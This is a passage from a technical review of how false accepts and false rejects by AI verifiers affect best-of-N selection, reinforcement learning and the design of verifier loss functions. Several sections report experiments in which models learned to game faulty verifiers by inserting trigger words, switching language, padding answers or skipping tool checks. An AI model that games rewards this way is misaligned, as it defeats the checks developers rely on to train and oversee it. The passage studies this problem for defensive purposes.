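The tester accepted a larger share of the wrong formulations than of the correct ones, so filtering lowered the share of correct candidates from 34% to 27%. False rejects caused the drop. If the tester had rejected the same wrong formulations but none of the correct ones, the share would have risen to 54%.

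A test on planted errors would not have revealed the problem, because the tester caught them more easily than Qwen's own mistakes. Li and Hai also assembled a panel of 60 correct formulations and 132 with one deliberate change each. The tester accepted 43% of the correct formulations and 21% of the altered ones, a t/f of 2, so it should have improved selection.

Drawing more candidates would not have fixed this either. Correct formulations of the same problem respond alike when a capacity changes, so the tester tends to reject either all of them or none. If it rejects them all and a wrong formulation passes, the system submits a wrong answer. With more candidates, a wrong formulation is more likely to pass. When the tester rejected every candidate, the system went back to the plain majority vote, which limited the damage.

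A high false-reject rate is not always harmful. DeepSeek-V4-flash, the judge in the table, rejected over a third of the correct formulations, but it accepted so few wrong ones that it was the best selector Li and Hai tried on NL4OPT. It scored 43.9%, compared with 39.3% for the majority vote.

A verifier that avoids false rejects can also fail to improve selection. Li and Hai designed their own tests that a correct formulation always passes. One checks that extra capacity never makes the best result worse. The tests flagged none of the 326 correct formulations, but they missed many errors. On MAMO EasyLP, filtering with them scored 42.4%, slightly below the plain vote.

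The tests were also no longer perfect on real candidates, where they relied on a language model to identify the role of each number in the problem. Li and Hai examined 155 formulations from NL4OPT that the tests had flagged even though their optimal value was correct. In 77% of cases, the language model had misread the problem. In the other 23%, the formulation was faulty and had reached the correct value by accident, so the tests were right to flag it and only the comparison of optimal values made it look like a false reject.

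The choice of filter mattered much less with a stronger generator. When DeepSeek-V4-flash wrote the formulations, the share of MAMO EasyLP problems with at least one correct candidate rose from 57% to 86%, and the results of the selection methods differed by at most half a percentage point.

### What a replay can and cannot show

Replaying recorded outputs isolates the effect of the selection rule because nothing else changes between comparisons. The results apply to the recorded generator and tasks, and can differ for another generator. Bae checked this by generating new samples from three Qwen2.5 models on 200 of the harder MATH-500 problems. For the weakest model, using a related model's past results raised the share of problems solved by 1.8 to 2.6 percentage points at four attempts each. For a stronger model that already solved most of the problems, the same method lowered the share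 by up to 4.2 points, or up to 10.9 with a different rule for choosing the next problem.

Experiments that select among recorded outputs are especially likely to miss problems caused by rare outputs. Suppose one output in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the verifier and gets the highest score. A set of 200 recorded outputs has an 82% chance of containing no such output, and the experiment would then show no problem, however many of the 200 the verifier selects among.

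The recorded outputs for a task can also include no correct ones. Stroebl and colleagues collected 1,000 programs per HumanEval task from Command Light, a weak model, and on a substantial fraction of the tasks no program passed the tests. Because the precision of the tests on those tasks is unknown, the researchers could give only upper and lower bounds for the model's accuracy with unlimited attempts.

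Collections of recorded outputs are even smaller for coding agents, because each attempt is expensive. Iyengar found no public collection with more than about 25 labelled attempts per issue by the same agent, and he could test selection among at most 16 attempts. Testing 64 attempts on each issue in SWE-Bench Verified would take about 32,000 runs.

Formulas fitted to a small store of recorded outputs can extend the results to more attempts, but not reliably. With a simulated pass-or-fail verifier, Iyengar used 32 attempts per task to predict success at up to 8,192, with an average error of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for a power law. When the highest-scoring software patch was selected, the power law did better, with an error of 1.6 points compared with 3.3 for Iyengar's predictions. Top-score selection depends on the few highest scores, and a small store provides little information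 about them.

Replays also treat attempts as independent. An agent that reads a failed test and revises its program produces attempts that depend on the verifier's earlier verdicts. A false reject could lead it to change a correct program, and a false accept would end the revisions too soon. Bae notes that his results don't cover such retries. Stored outputs also can't show how a generator changes when it trains on a verifier's verdicts, because they date from before that training.

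## Experiments in which the selected outputs train a model

Developers use verifiers in training in two ways. They can sample answers, keep those the verifier accepts, and train the model to imitate them or to prefer them to rejected ones. They can also use reinforcement learning, which rewards accepted answers and updates the model to make them more likely. Either way, a false accept also affects later answers, because the model learns to write similar ones.

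Most of the experiments below use group-relative training, in which the model answers each question several times. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

### The link with rejection sampling

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty, with weight β, for departing from the starting model. Under an accept/reject reward, the best possible model multiplies the original probability of each accepted answer by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. The proportions among accepted answers don't change. As β shrinks towards zero, the model approaches the original distribution restricted to accepted answers, which is what rejection sampling produces. This is the result of Dorner and colleagues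 mentioned earlier. For the coding model with p = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, accuracy is 35% at β = 1 and 68% at β = 0.2, and it approaches the precision ceiling of 69% as β shrinks further.

Training on accepted answers directly targets the same distribution. Dorner and colleagues cite Xiong and colleagues, who found such training competitive with reinforcement learning on the same reward. Dorner and colleagues suggest that the accuracy limit for selection may therefore apply to trained models too.

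The proof assumes that the verifier gives the same verdict each time it judges a given answer. Under that assumption, a second round of training does not improve accuracy, because the verifier already accepts everything the new model writes, including the 31% that is wrong. If the verifier instead errs independently at random each time it judges an answer, the second round multiplies the odds of correctness by t/f again, and accuracy rises from 69% to 95%. With such random errors, reinforcement learning gives a correct answer an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, so the best model under a vanishing penalty gives only correct answers. Random errors do not help selection in this way when the verifier judges each candidate only once.

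*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on the question or on features of the answer, such as its format. A model can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error but not a random one.

### Training on accepted answers

Rao and colleagues studied a method that samples N answers per problem, pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one and trains the model to prefer the accepted one. Because the tasks vary in difficulty, a larger N brings in problems that the model rarely solves, and more of the accepted answers to those problems are wrong.

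To measure this, they generated up to eight answers per problem with Qwen3-8B and checked the final answers against a reference. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected answer. Three mathematics PhDs re-graded 100 accepted answers from each group without knowing which group an answer came from. Two language models re-graded 1,000 from each group.

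| Share of accepted answers graded wrong | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With 100 answers per group, the rise from 28% to 35% could be chance, but the rise to 49% is too large to be chance. The model judges' results follow the same trend, but the experts found about twice as many wrong answers as the DeepSeek model and four times as many as the Qwen model. Filtering training data with such a model judge would therefore leave many false accepts. Even if every answer that the DeepSeek model failed was wrong, removing those answers from the last group would only reduce the share of wrong answers from 49% to about 33%.

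Many of these false accepts may have had the right final answer. The model judges' instructions required sound reasoning as well as a correct answer, and Rao and colleagues give examples of correct answers with faulty derivations. In one, the working turns into unrelated words before the expected number appears.

The extra false accepts did little visible harm to the trained models. As N increased from 2 to 16, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 21.7% to 20.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but rose from 56.7% to 57.8% for Qwen3-4B. When Rao and colleagues gave every version of the Llama model 5,000 training pairs, accuracy was 21.3% or 21.4% at every N.

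Rao and colleagues also replaced 20% of the reference answers with "0", so the verifier rejected correct answers to those problems and accepted a wrong one. The method found answers matching the false reference in 28.1% of cases with N = 16 and 4.3% with N = 2. Yet after four rounds, the N = 16 model scored 19.1% and the N = 2 model 12.7%. They attribute the lower score to a shortage of training pairs, but the corruption had removed only 12% of the pairs, so the cause is unclear.

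The alternative method samples only two answers. If both fail, the model receives a failed attempt and the reference answer and writes a corrected solution. That solution is used for training only if its reasoning still leads to the reference answer after the answer is removed from it. The model trained this way reached 20.4% with the corrupted references and 22.2% with the original ones.

### The same verifier as selector and as reward

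Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, used the same faulty verifiers for selection and for training. OLMo-2 1B, a small base model, generated answers to GSM8K problems. To make the verifiers faulty, Hou either flipped a share of an exact answer checker's verdicts or replaced the checker with one that checked only the answer's format.

For selection, each verifier chose among 32 stored answers to each of 512 questions. Selecting with the exact checker raised accuracy from 20.9% to 77.2%. For training, each verifier supplied the reward for 80 steps of group-relative training, and the exact checker then scored the trained model. Training with the exact checker raised accuracy from 18.3% to 44.4%. The table shows the share of each gain that remained when each faulty verifier replaced the exact checker.

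| Verifier | Gain kept in selection | Gain kept in training, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 57% | 91% and 106% |
| 30% of verdicts flipped | 14% | 61% and 83% |
| Format check only | About 1% | 30% and 16% |

The flipped verdicts did much more damage to selection than to training. One of Hou's two explanations is that training averages many verdicts, so random errors partly cancel, while in selection each submission depends on one candidate's verdict.

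The other explanation, which Hou emphasizes, is that flips only shift and shrink the expected reward, and that computing advantages cancels both effects exactly. It cancels the shift but not the shrinkage, because the trainer divides by the standard deviation of the flipped rewards, which are still zeros and ones. For a large group with p = 0.2 and 10% of verdicts flipped, the expected difference in advantage between a correct and a wrong answer is about 73% of what it would be without flips. The optimizer may compensate for some of this because it rescales its updates.

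The two columns use different reference points. Selection with the exact checker reaches the highest accuracy that the stored answers allow, while 80 steps of training may stop well short of what the model could learn. The training column therefore shows that 10% noise barely slowed a short run, but it is weak evidence about final accuracy. There was also only one comparison run with the exact checker. The 30% figures come from a different set of questions, where the exact checker's gain was only 9 points, so a 2-point difference between runs looks large by comparison.

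The format check made systematic errors, accepting about 93% of the base model's wrong answers. Training against it produced the required format 97% of the time but lost most of the gain in accuracy.

### The case that an imperfect verifier is good enough

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, using the dataset's unit tests as the reward. In their main experiment, they sometimes inverted every test result for the whole group of answers to a question, deciding at random each time the question came up. Without inversions, the model reached an average test score of 0.890. Inverting up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than one percentage point, although the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points. Inverting 30% lowered it by about two points, and at 40% performance dropped substantially.

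Inverting a whole group reverses every advantage in it. If this happens with probability q, the average signal is 1 − 2q times the clean one, so at 20% it keeps its direction and 60% of its strength. Errors that affect single answers also scramble the ranking within a group, and they did more harm. At a rate of 10%, they lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while inverting whole groups lowered it to 0.891.

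This design can't establish whether false accepts or false rejects are worse, because swapping their rates in the version with unequal error rates leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged, apart from the effect of a small format penalty. It also doesn't cover errors that persist when the same question comes up again.

Two further runs used model judges, whose errors are more realistic. Training with a 30B judge reached a best score of 0.871. Training with a 4B judge reached 0.704, after which the true score fell while the judge's reward rose. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct results, but the 4B judge had lower precision. A model that learned to exploit the judge's false accepts would produce this pattern, though the experiment didn't identify the cause.

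*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, a follow-up by Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), used model judges to grade medical, legal and financial answers against lists of criteria, and three stronger models to score the trained models. Judges chosen by two low-cost methods came within 1 to 3 points of the best judge on average, and cut the estimated grading cost by about 99% relative to the stronger models.

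A judge's agreement with the stronger models didn't reliably predict the result of training against it. On the hard medical tasks, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had about the same agreement score (0.76). Training Qwen3 8B against Gemma 4 26B gave one of the best results, but training it against itself left it worse than before training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* doesn't separate false accepts from false rejects, so its results don't show whether the failed run came from the model learning to produce answers that it wrongly accepted as a judge. The stronger models could also share errors with the judges used in training, which would hide some of the damage.

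### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues added specific errors to a perfect checker of decimal arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, which start at about 20% accuracy and reach about 90% when trained with the perfect checker.

| Error added to the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random false accepts or false rejects | Delay |
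| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right number | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapse |

The systematic false rejects caused only delays, because the models learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated words that the language detector misread. False accepts stalled learning. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every answer earned the reward by about step 50, so the reward rarely distinguished better answers from worse ones.

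The two trigger words had different effects because the models learned a style of answer along with the word. Answers with "Certainly" still contained ordinary working, while those with "python" contained imitation code followed by an invented output. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with the perfect checker.

Egashira and colleagues measured this link by averaging the true advantage of the answers that contained a trigger. Common triggers led to collapse when they were associated with worse answers and to a plateau when they were associated with better ones. Rare triggers associated with worse answers tended to disappear during training.

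The initial false-accept rate predicted the results poorly. Accepting near misses only above the right number, or only below it, lowered the rate but gave worse results, probably because it pushed the model to over- or underestimate. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten mostly repaired the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step.

The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible, because the controlled noise in the optimistic experiments contained nothing for a model to exploit. But Egashira and colleagues chose their triggers by hand and tested only one kind of task, so their results don't show how often ordinary verifiers contain errors that a model will find.

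*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested how false accepts affect training, using the natural errors of MBPP's unit tests, which accept the same wrong program every time. One group of models trained on the original tests, which average three per task, and another on about 100 extra tests per task. Zhang scored both groups on new tasks with the extra tests. In the main experiment, with a 1.5B model and 400 steps, false accepts inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but the two groups' scores on new tasks differed by only 0.2 points, with an upper bound of 0.75.

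About half of the rewarded false accepts were wrong programs, and the rest were artefacts of the tests. They didn't become more frequent during training, even when it was continued to twice the length, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. Persistent false accepts are therefore not enough to cause a collapse. One likely reason is that each weak test suite accepted different mistakes, so no single habit increased reward across many tasks. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might still learn such a habit.

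### Whether false accepts are still the worse error

For random errors, the evidence doesn't show that false accepts are worse than false rejects. Gupta and Joshi explain that such errors scale the learning signal by t − f, before division by the standard deviation, so a one-percentage-point increase in either error rate reduces the signal by the same amount. The precision ceiling in selection depends on t/f. Of the two GSM8K reward models in the audits, AceMath-7B-RM has a t/f about ten times that of Llama3.1-8B-ORM, but their t − f values are closer, at 0.59 and 0.46. If their errors were random, AceMath-7B-RM would be a far better selector but only a somewhat better source of rewards.

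Experiments with random errors disagree on whether false accepts or false rejects do more damage. Rad and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, held t − f at 0.3 in a coding task. The final score was 20.8 without errors, 16.0 when most errors were false rejects, and 14.6 when most were false accepts. Mitsuhashi and colleagues, cited in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), found that random false rejects did more damage on GSM8K.

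When a model can learn to trigger a verifier's errors, false accepts are clearly worse than false rejects. The reason, according to *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), is that false accepts identify answers that earn the reward without solving the task. Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4B model to explain access-control decisions by naming the facts that determined them. One of their verifiers checked only that the named facts were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize extra facts. The model learned to name seven or eight facts, though in one late example only three mattered. Its score from the verifier reached 0.94 while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.87.

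Ordinary model judges have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi report that training against one judge turned 94% of a model's outputs into the phrase "Thought Process:". When they trained against another judge, 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The natural false rejects they list did less damage. When Xu and colleagues corrected a rule-based checker's false rejects, the trained model's score rose from 51.8 to 54.5.

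False rejects can still stop learning on hard questions. If the model is right 5% of the time and answers each question eight times, a verifier with no errors accepts at least one answer in 34% of these groups of eight. If the verifier rejects half of the correct answers, this falls to 18%, and the model learns nothing from the other groups. In the audit by Yin and colleagues, many model-written verifiers rejected every correct answer to a task. Such a verifier gives no useful signal, however long training lasts.

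## How a limit on errors enters a training objective

Developers can also train the verifier. Training minimizes a quantity called the loss, and the choice of loss affects which errors the verifier makes. Some losses assign a penalty to each kind of error, some cap one of the error rates, and some depend only on how the verifier's scores compare with each other.

### Cross-entropy and imbalanced labels

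Developers typically train process reward models with cross-entropy, according to Agrawal and colleagues. The verifier gives each output a probability s of being correct. The loss is −log s if the output is correct and −log(1 − s) if it is wrong. For a wrong output, the loss is 4.6 when s is 0.99 and 0.9 when s is 0.6.

Suppose that a fraction q of the outputs that look alike to the verifier are correct. Their average loss is −q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s), which is lowest at s = q. Cross-entropy therefore rewards accurate probabilities. Neither t nor f appears in it, and both depend on the threshold that someone later applies to s. At the usual threshold of 0.5, an ideal verifier minimizes its total share of wrong verdicts:

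error = p(1 − t) + (1 − p)f

Rigollet and Tong (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*, contrast this sum with a direct limit on one of the two error rates. The sum weights the error rates by the shares of correct and wrong outputs in the data, which are usually unrelated to the harm each error causes.

In PRM800K, a widely used set of labelled reasoning steps, Agrawal and colleagues count 73.1% of steps as correct but only 14.2% of whole solutions, because one wrong step makes a solution wrong. Correct steps are 2.7 times as common as wrong ones, so a one-point rise in the false reject rate adds 2.7 times as much to the overall error as a one-point rise in the false accept rate. An ideal verifier trained on these labels, with a threshold of 0.5, accepts a step unless its features are more than 2.7 times as common among wrong steps as among correct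 ones. If developers use this verifier where only one step in five is correct, it will accept some steps that have an 8% chance of being correct.

Agrawal and colleagues attribute the leniency of process reward models to this imbalance, together with cross-entropy. One such model, Qwen-PRM-7B, accepts 95% of correct steps on PRMBench and 69% of wrong ones. Their explanation is plausible but incomplete. For an ideal verifier, imbalance only shifts the scores, and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.73 would undo the shift. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, is also lenient on PRMBench, as noted earlier, so step labels may not be the only cause.

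### A price for each error

A weighted loss charges w_fa for a false accept and w_fr for a false reject. If an output is correct with probability q, accepting it costs w_fa(1 − q) on average and rejecting it costs w_fr × q. Accepting is cheaper when

q > w_fa / (w_fa + w_fr)

With w_fa = 4 and w_fr = 1, the threshold is 0.8. The threshold follows the earlier rule for submitting an answer when a wrong one carries a penalty of c, with c = w_fa/w_fr.

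A developer can build the weights into cross-entropy by multiplying −log s by w_fr and −log(1 − s) by w_fa. The score that minimizes expected loss is then w_fr × q / (w_fr × q + w_fa(1 − q)), which exceeds 0.5 only when q exceeds the threshold above. This score is no longer the probability of being correct, which matters if the system multiplies step scores to get a solution score. With w_fr = 1 and w_fa = 4, a step that is 95% likely to be correct scores 0.83, and ten such steps give a solution score of 0.15 instead of 0.60.

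The weights set the penalty for each type of error, but the resulting error rates depend on the data. Suppose a verifier can sort the coding model's programs into three groups. A group's likelihood ratio is the share of all correct programs that fall in it divided by the share of all wrong programs that do.

| Group | Correct programs | Wrong programs | Likelihood ratio | q at p = 0.5 | q at p = 0.2 | q at p = 0.02 |
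|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 2% | 25 | 96% | 86% | 34% |
| Middle | 40% | 8% | 5 | 83% | 56% | 9% |
| Low | 10% | 90% | 0.11 | 10% | 3% | 0.2% |

Accepting the high and middle groups gives t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. With a threshold of 0.8, a verifier that takes p into account accepts both groups at p = 0.5, so f is 10%. At p = 0.2 it accepts only the high group, and f is 2%. At p = 0.02 it accepts nothing. The verifier should behave this way, with the same weights in all three cases, if those weights reflect the actual harm from each error. But a developer who wants f below 5% can't tell from the weights whether the verifier will achieve it.

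### The same price as a reward for a judge

A model judge trained by reinforcement learning can receive a similar price through its reward. Suppose it earns 1 for a right verdict, 0 for a false reject and −L for a false accept. Accepting earns q − L(1 − q) on average, and rejecting earns 1 − q, so the judge should accept when

q > (1 + L) / (2 + L)

This is the weighted loss with w_fa = 1 + L and w_fr = 1. The threshold is 0.5 at L = 0, 0.6 at L = 0.5 and 0.8 at L = 3.

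The formula assumes that the judge maximizes its average reward, but group-relative training can break that assumption. Every verdict in a group concerns the same candidate. If the candidate is wrong, each reward is either 1 or −L, and subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives the same advantages whatever L is, so the threshold goes back to 0.5. The trainer could keep the penalty by skipping the division or using a reward with more than two values.

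The formula also takes q as given, although a judge can improve its estimate by examining the candidate. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a judge that can run its own tests on competitive programs. Of the training programs, 85% were wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would be right 85% of the time. When they rewarded only the verdict, the training reward rose, but accuracy on programs outside the training set stayed between 56% and 58%. The judge also went from 4.9 tool calls per program to fewer than one. A penalty for false accepts wouldn't discourage this shortcut, because a judge that rejects everything makes no false accepts.

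Deng and colleagues therefore made most of the reward for a correct rejection depend on evidence. Correctly rejecting a program earns 0.05 by itself, 0.20 if the judge also supplies a legal test input, and up to 1.00 if that input makes the program fail. Correctly accepting a program earns 1.00. If r is the average reward for rejecting a wrong program, and a false reject earns nothing, the threshold becomes (r + L)/(1 + r + L). For a judge that can write a legal input but can't find a failure, r is 0.20, so it should accept at any q above 17% if L = 0, and above 41% if L = 0.5. With r = 1, the thresholds would be 50% and 60%. Rewarding evidence therefore makes the judge more lenient towards programs it can't break, and the penalty L offsets part of this. In two matched runs, the larger penalty raised precision and lowered recall.

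A penalty on false accepts is only as reliable as the labels used to identify them. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, train one model as both generator and verifier on questions without reference answers, and penalize false accepts more heavily than false rejects. When the generator's answers mostly agree, the majority answer serves as the label. When agreement is low, the label is the most common answer among those the verifier itself accepts in more than half of its checks. If that label is wrong, accepting the correct answer counts as a false accept and receives the heavier penalty.

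### A cap on one error

A developer who wants a particular error rate can put it into the problem directly. The Neyman-Pearson problem, named after two statisticians who studied hypothesis tests, is to minimize one error rate while keeping the other at or below a cap α. With a cap on false accepts, it reads

minimize 1 − t, subject to f ≤ α

The solution is to accept outputs whose likelihood ratio is above some value k and reject those below it. At exactly k, the verifier accepts at random, just often enough to reach the cap α on wrong outputs. Accepting any group of outputs uses up some of the cap and gains some correct outputs. The likelihood ratio is the gain per unit of the cap used, so the verifier does best by accepting outputs with the highest ratios first and continuing until it reaches the cap.

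With α = 0.05, the verifier in the example first accepts the high group, which uses 0.02. Accepting all of the middle group would use another 0.08, but only 0.03 remains, so the verifier accepts 0.03/0.08 of it, or 37.5%. This gives t = 0.5 + 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.65.

The base accuracy p doesn't enter this calculation, so if correct and wrong programs keep the same features, the false accept rate f is 5% on easy and hard tasks alike. But precision falls from 76% at p = 0.2 to 21% at p = 0.02. A cap therefore has the opposite weakness to a penalty. It fixes how often wrong programs pass, but not whether an accepted program is worth submitting.

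Which error to cap depends on what happens to accepted outputs. If the system submits them automatically, false accepts do the harm. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, consider research problems where experts check everything the verifier accepts and valid solutions are rare. They cap false rejects and minimize false accepts. The number of reviews per valid solution found is

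1 + (1 − p)f / (pt)

If 2% of solutions are valid and a verifier accepts 95% of the valid ones, cutting the share of invalid solutions it accepts from 30% to 10% lowers the average number of reviews needed to find a valid solution from 16.5 to 6.2. Nie and colleagues apply their cap on errors with a threshold. They trained part of their verifier by ordinary group-relative reinforcement learning, with no cap in the objective.

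With the right threshold, an ideal verifier trained with ordinary cross-entropy would solve the Neyman-Pearson problem for any cap. Its score s would be the true probability that an output is correct, so s/(1 − s) would equal the likelihood ratio times p/(1 − p), where p is the overall probability that an output is correct. Ranking outputs by s would therefore also rank them by likelihood ratio. A cap in the training objective can help only because real verifiers have limited capacity and data, and may have to get some outputs wrong to get others right. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, make a similar point about limits on how many examples a classifier accepts. A developer can meet such a limit by moving the threshold after training, but training under the limit can produce a better classifier at that operating point.

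### Why a weight can't always replace a cap

A developer could try different weights until f meets the cap. In the example at p = 0.2, any ratio w_fa/w_fr between 1.25 and 6.25 makes accepting only the high group the best choice, which gives f = 0.02. If the ratio is just below 1.25, f jumps to 0.10. At exactly 1.25, every f between 0.02 and 0.10 has the same loss, so no ratio makes 0.05 the only best value of f.

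The problem can be worse when the tradeoff curve is non-convex. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the example of minimizing cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit such as 0.5. The penalized version minimizes cos x + c sin x. For any c below 1, the answer is x = π/2, where sin x is 1 and breaks the limit. For any c above 1, it is x = 0, where sin x is 0 and cos x is at its largest. No coefficient gives sin x = 0.5. A neural network's training problem can also have a non-convex tradeoff curve, and a developer can't easily find out in advance whether it does.

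Even when a suitable penalty coefficient exists, finding it may take several training runs. In an experiment that Ramirez and colleagues replicate, half of a network's parameters had to be zero, and a systematic search for the coefficient took seven runs. They also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of the fixed coefficients they tried came within a percentage point of the target, while a method that adjusts the coefficient during training came that close over a wide range of settings. Neither requirement limited an error rate. Ramirez and colleagues accept that fixed penalties may be suitable when a quantity is a preference rather than a requirement.

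### Training under a cap, step by step

The usual method for adjusting the coefficient uses a Lagrangian, which adds the excess over the cap to the objective:

(1 − t) + λ(f − α)

The multiplier λ sets how heavily the objective penalizes false accepts. Training alternates between improving the verifier with λ fixed and adjusting λ, which rises while f is above the cap and falls while f is below it.

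The error rates in this formula come from counting wrong verdicts. A small change to the network usually changes no verdicts, so the rates stay the same and their gradient is zero. Training therefore needs a surrogate that changes gradually with the score. If the verifier accepts scores of 0 or more, a common surrogate is the hinge loss, which is max(0, 1 + score) for a wrong output and max(0, 1 − score) for a correct one. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) works through a Neyman-Pearson problem with these two formulas.

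Cotter and colleagues use the surrogate only where they need a gradient. The multiplier's update needs just the value of f, so they count actual errors there. With a cap of 0.05, one round of a simple version could go as follows:

1. The verifier accepts 12 of the 100 wrong outputs in a batch, so f = 0.12.
2. The multiplier was 2 and its step size is 5, so it becomes 2 + 5 × (0.12 − 0.05) = 2.35.
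3. The trainer takes a gradient step to reduce the average hinge loss on correct outputs plus 2.35 times the average hinge loss on wrong ones. The pressure to lower the scores of wrong outputs is now 17.5% stronger than before.

If f is 0.03 in the next batch, the multiplier falls to 2.25. It never goes below zero.

Counting errors matters because the average hinge loss can be much higher than the error rate. Suppose 5 of 100 wrong outputs score 0.2 and the other 95 score −0.8. The verifier accepts 5% of them, which meets the cap, but the average hinge loss is 0.25. A multiplier updated with the hinge loss would keep rising, and the verifier would reject more and more correct outputs even though it already met the cap. In an extreme case, Cotter and colleagues used the hinge for both updates when training a classifier on bank marketing data under fairness constraints, and the final classifier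 always predicted the more common class.

*Implicit Rate-Constrained Optimization of Non-decomposable Objectives* (2021) removes the multiplier by treating the threshold as a function of the network's parameters. As the parameters change, the threshold changes to keep meeting the requirement, and the gradient includes the effect of that change. In the paper's experiments, this method gave fewer false negatives at a fixed false-positive rate than existing multiplier methods.

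Constraints can be more specific than one overall cap. Cotter and colleagues show how to limit errors separately on chosen subsets of the data, or to require high accuracy on a small set of cases that a classifier should never get wrong. For a verifier, the subsets could be kinds of task or different generators, and the small set could hold empty answers and other known exploits. These constraints would address the uneven errors found in the audits, where the average error rate was often acceptable even though errors were very common on a few tasks. Cotter and colleagues didn't test them on verifiers of AI outputs.

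### What the cap does not guarantee

With a neural network, the training loop may never settle, because the multiplier and the verifier can keep adjusting in response to each other, moving f above and below the cap. Cotter and colleagues prove their guarantee for a random mixture of models saved during training, and they assume an optimizer stronger than gradient descent. With one constraint, a mixture of two models is enough. In the coding example, one model would accept only the high group and the other would accept the high and middle groups. Using the first for 62.5% of verdicts and the second for 37.5% gives f = 0.05 and t = 0.65, the same as the exact solution.

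A cap that holds on the training data can also fail on new data. In one experiment, Cotter and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending from criminal records while limiting how far true-positive rates could differ between groups. The constrained mixture exceeded the limit by 0.04 percentage points on the training data, 8.5 points on the validation set and 1.1 points on the test set. The validation and test sets had only 612 and 1,225 people, so chance probably explains part of the difference.

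Rigollet and Tong deal with this by training under a stricter cap, α − κ/√n, where n is the number of wrong examples. Their formula for κ makes the original cap hold with a chosen probability, but it is very conservative. With a hinge loss, ten simple classifiers combined, and 95% confidence, κ is about 13.8. If α = 0.05, the stricter cap is then positive only when n exceeds about 77,000.

Making the cap slightly stricter can also lower t sharply, however large n is. If the verifier in the example can't accept at random, lowering the cap from 0.10 to 0.099 means it can accept only the high group instead of both the high and middle groups, and t falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Rigollet and Tong prove that such jumps can occur when training counts errors directly, which is why they use a smooth loss.

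Checking a very low cap on the false-accept rate takes many wrong outputs. With only 200, the lowest nonzero rate that can be measured is 0.5%. A verifier with a true false-accept rate of 0.4% has a 45% chance of accepting none of them, so even zero false accepts wouldn't establish that a cap of 0.1% holds. Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026), in *Extreme Binary Classification*, argue that weighted losses, Neyman-Pearson training and threshold adjustment all fail when the cap allows less than one error in the available examples. To handle caps this low, they assume a shape for the tail of the score distribution, which the same few examples can hardly check.

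### Losses that compare scores

Best-of-N needs no threshold, only a correct output at the top. A pairwise loss trains for this by comparing a correct output with a wrong one:

loss = −log σ(m), where m = score of the correct output − score of the wrong output

Here σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) turns the margin m into a number between 0 and 1. The gradient pushes the correct output's score up and the wrong output's score down with strength σ(−m), which is 0.12 if the correct output leads by 2 points, 0.5 if the two are level and 0.88 if the wrong output leads by 2.

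Adding the same constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change the margins, so it doesn't change a pairwise loss. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1 on one prompt, while on another they score 4 and 2. Both margins are 2, and best-of-2 picks the correct answer both times. But a shared threshold must be above 2 to reject the wrong answer on the second prompt and at most 1 to accept the correct answer on the first, so no threshold does both. A pairwise loss can therefore produce a verifier that ranks answers perfectly within each prompt but still has a high false-accept rate at any useful shared threshold.

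Pairs drawn from different prompts would remove this freedom. They would also train the verifier to tell easy prompts from hard ones, which helps when all prompts share a threshold but not in best-of-N.

Agrawal and colleagues train the verifier on pairs of steps instead of whole answers. Both steps in a pair continue the same partial solution, and the loss trains the verifier to score the correct one higher. This suits search that chooses among possible next steps. It suits best-of-N less exactly, because the loss lets the verifier add a different constant to the scores for each partial solution. Complete solutions soon diverge, so these constants don't cancel when the system compares them. Agrawal and colleagues nonetheless report better best-of-N results, so the scores may be comparable enough in practice.

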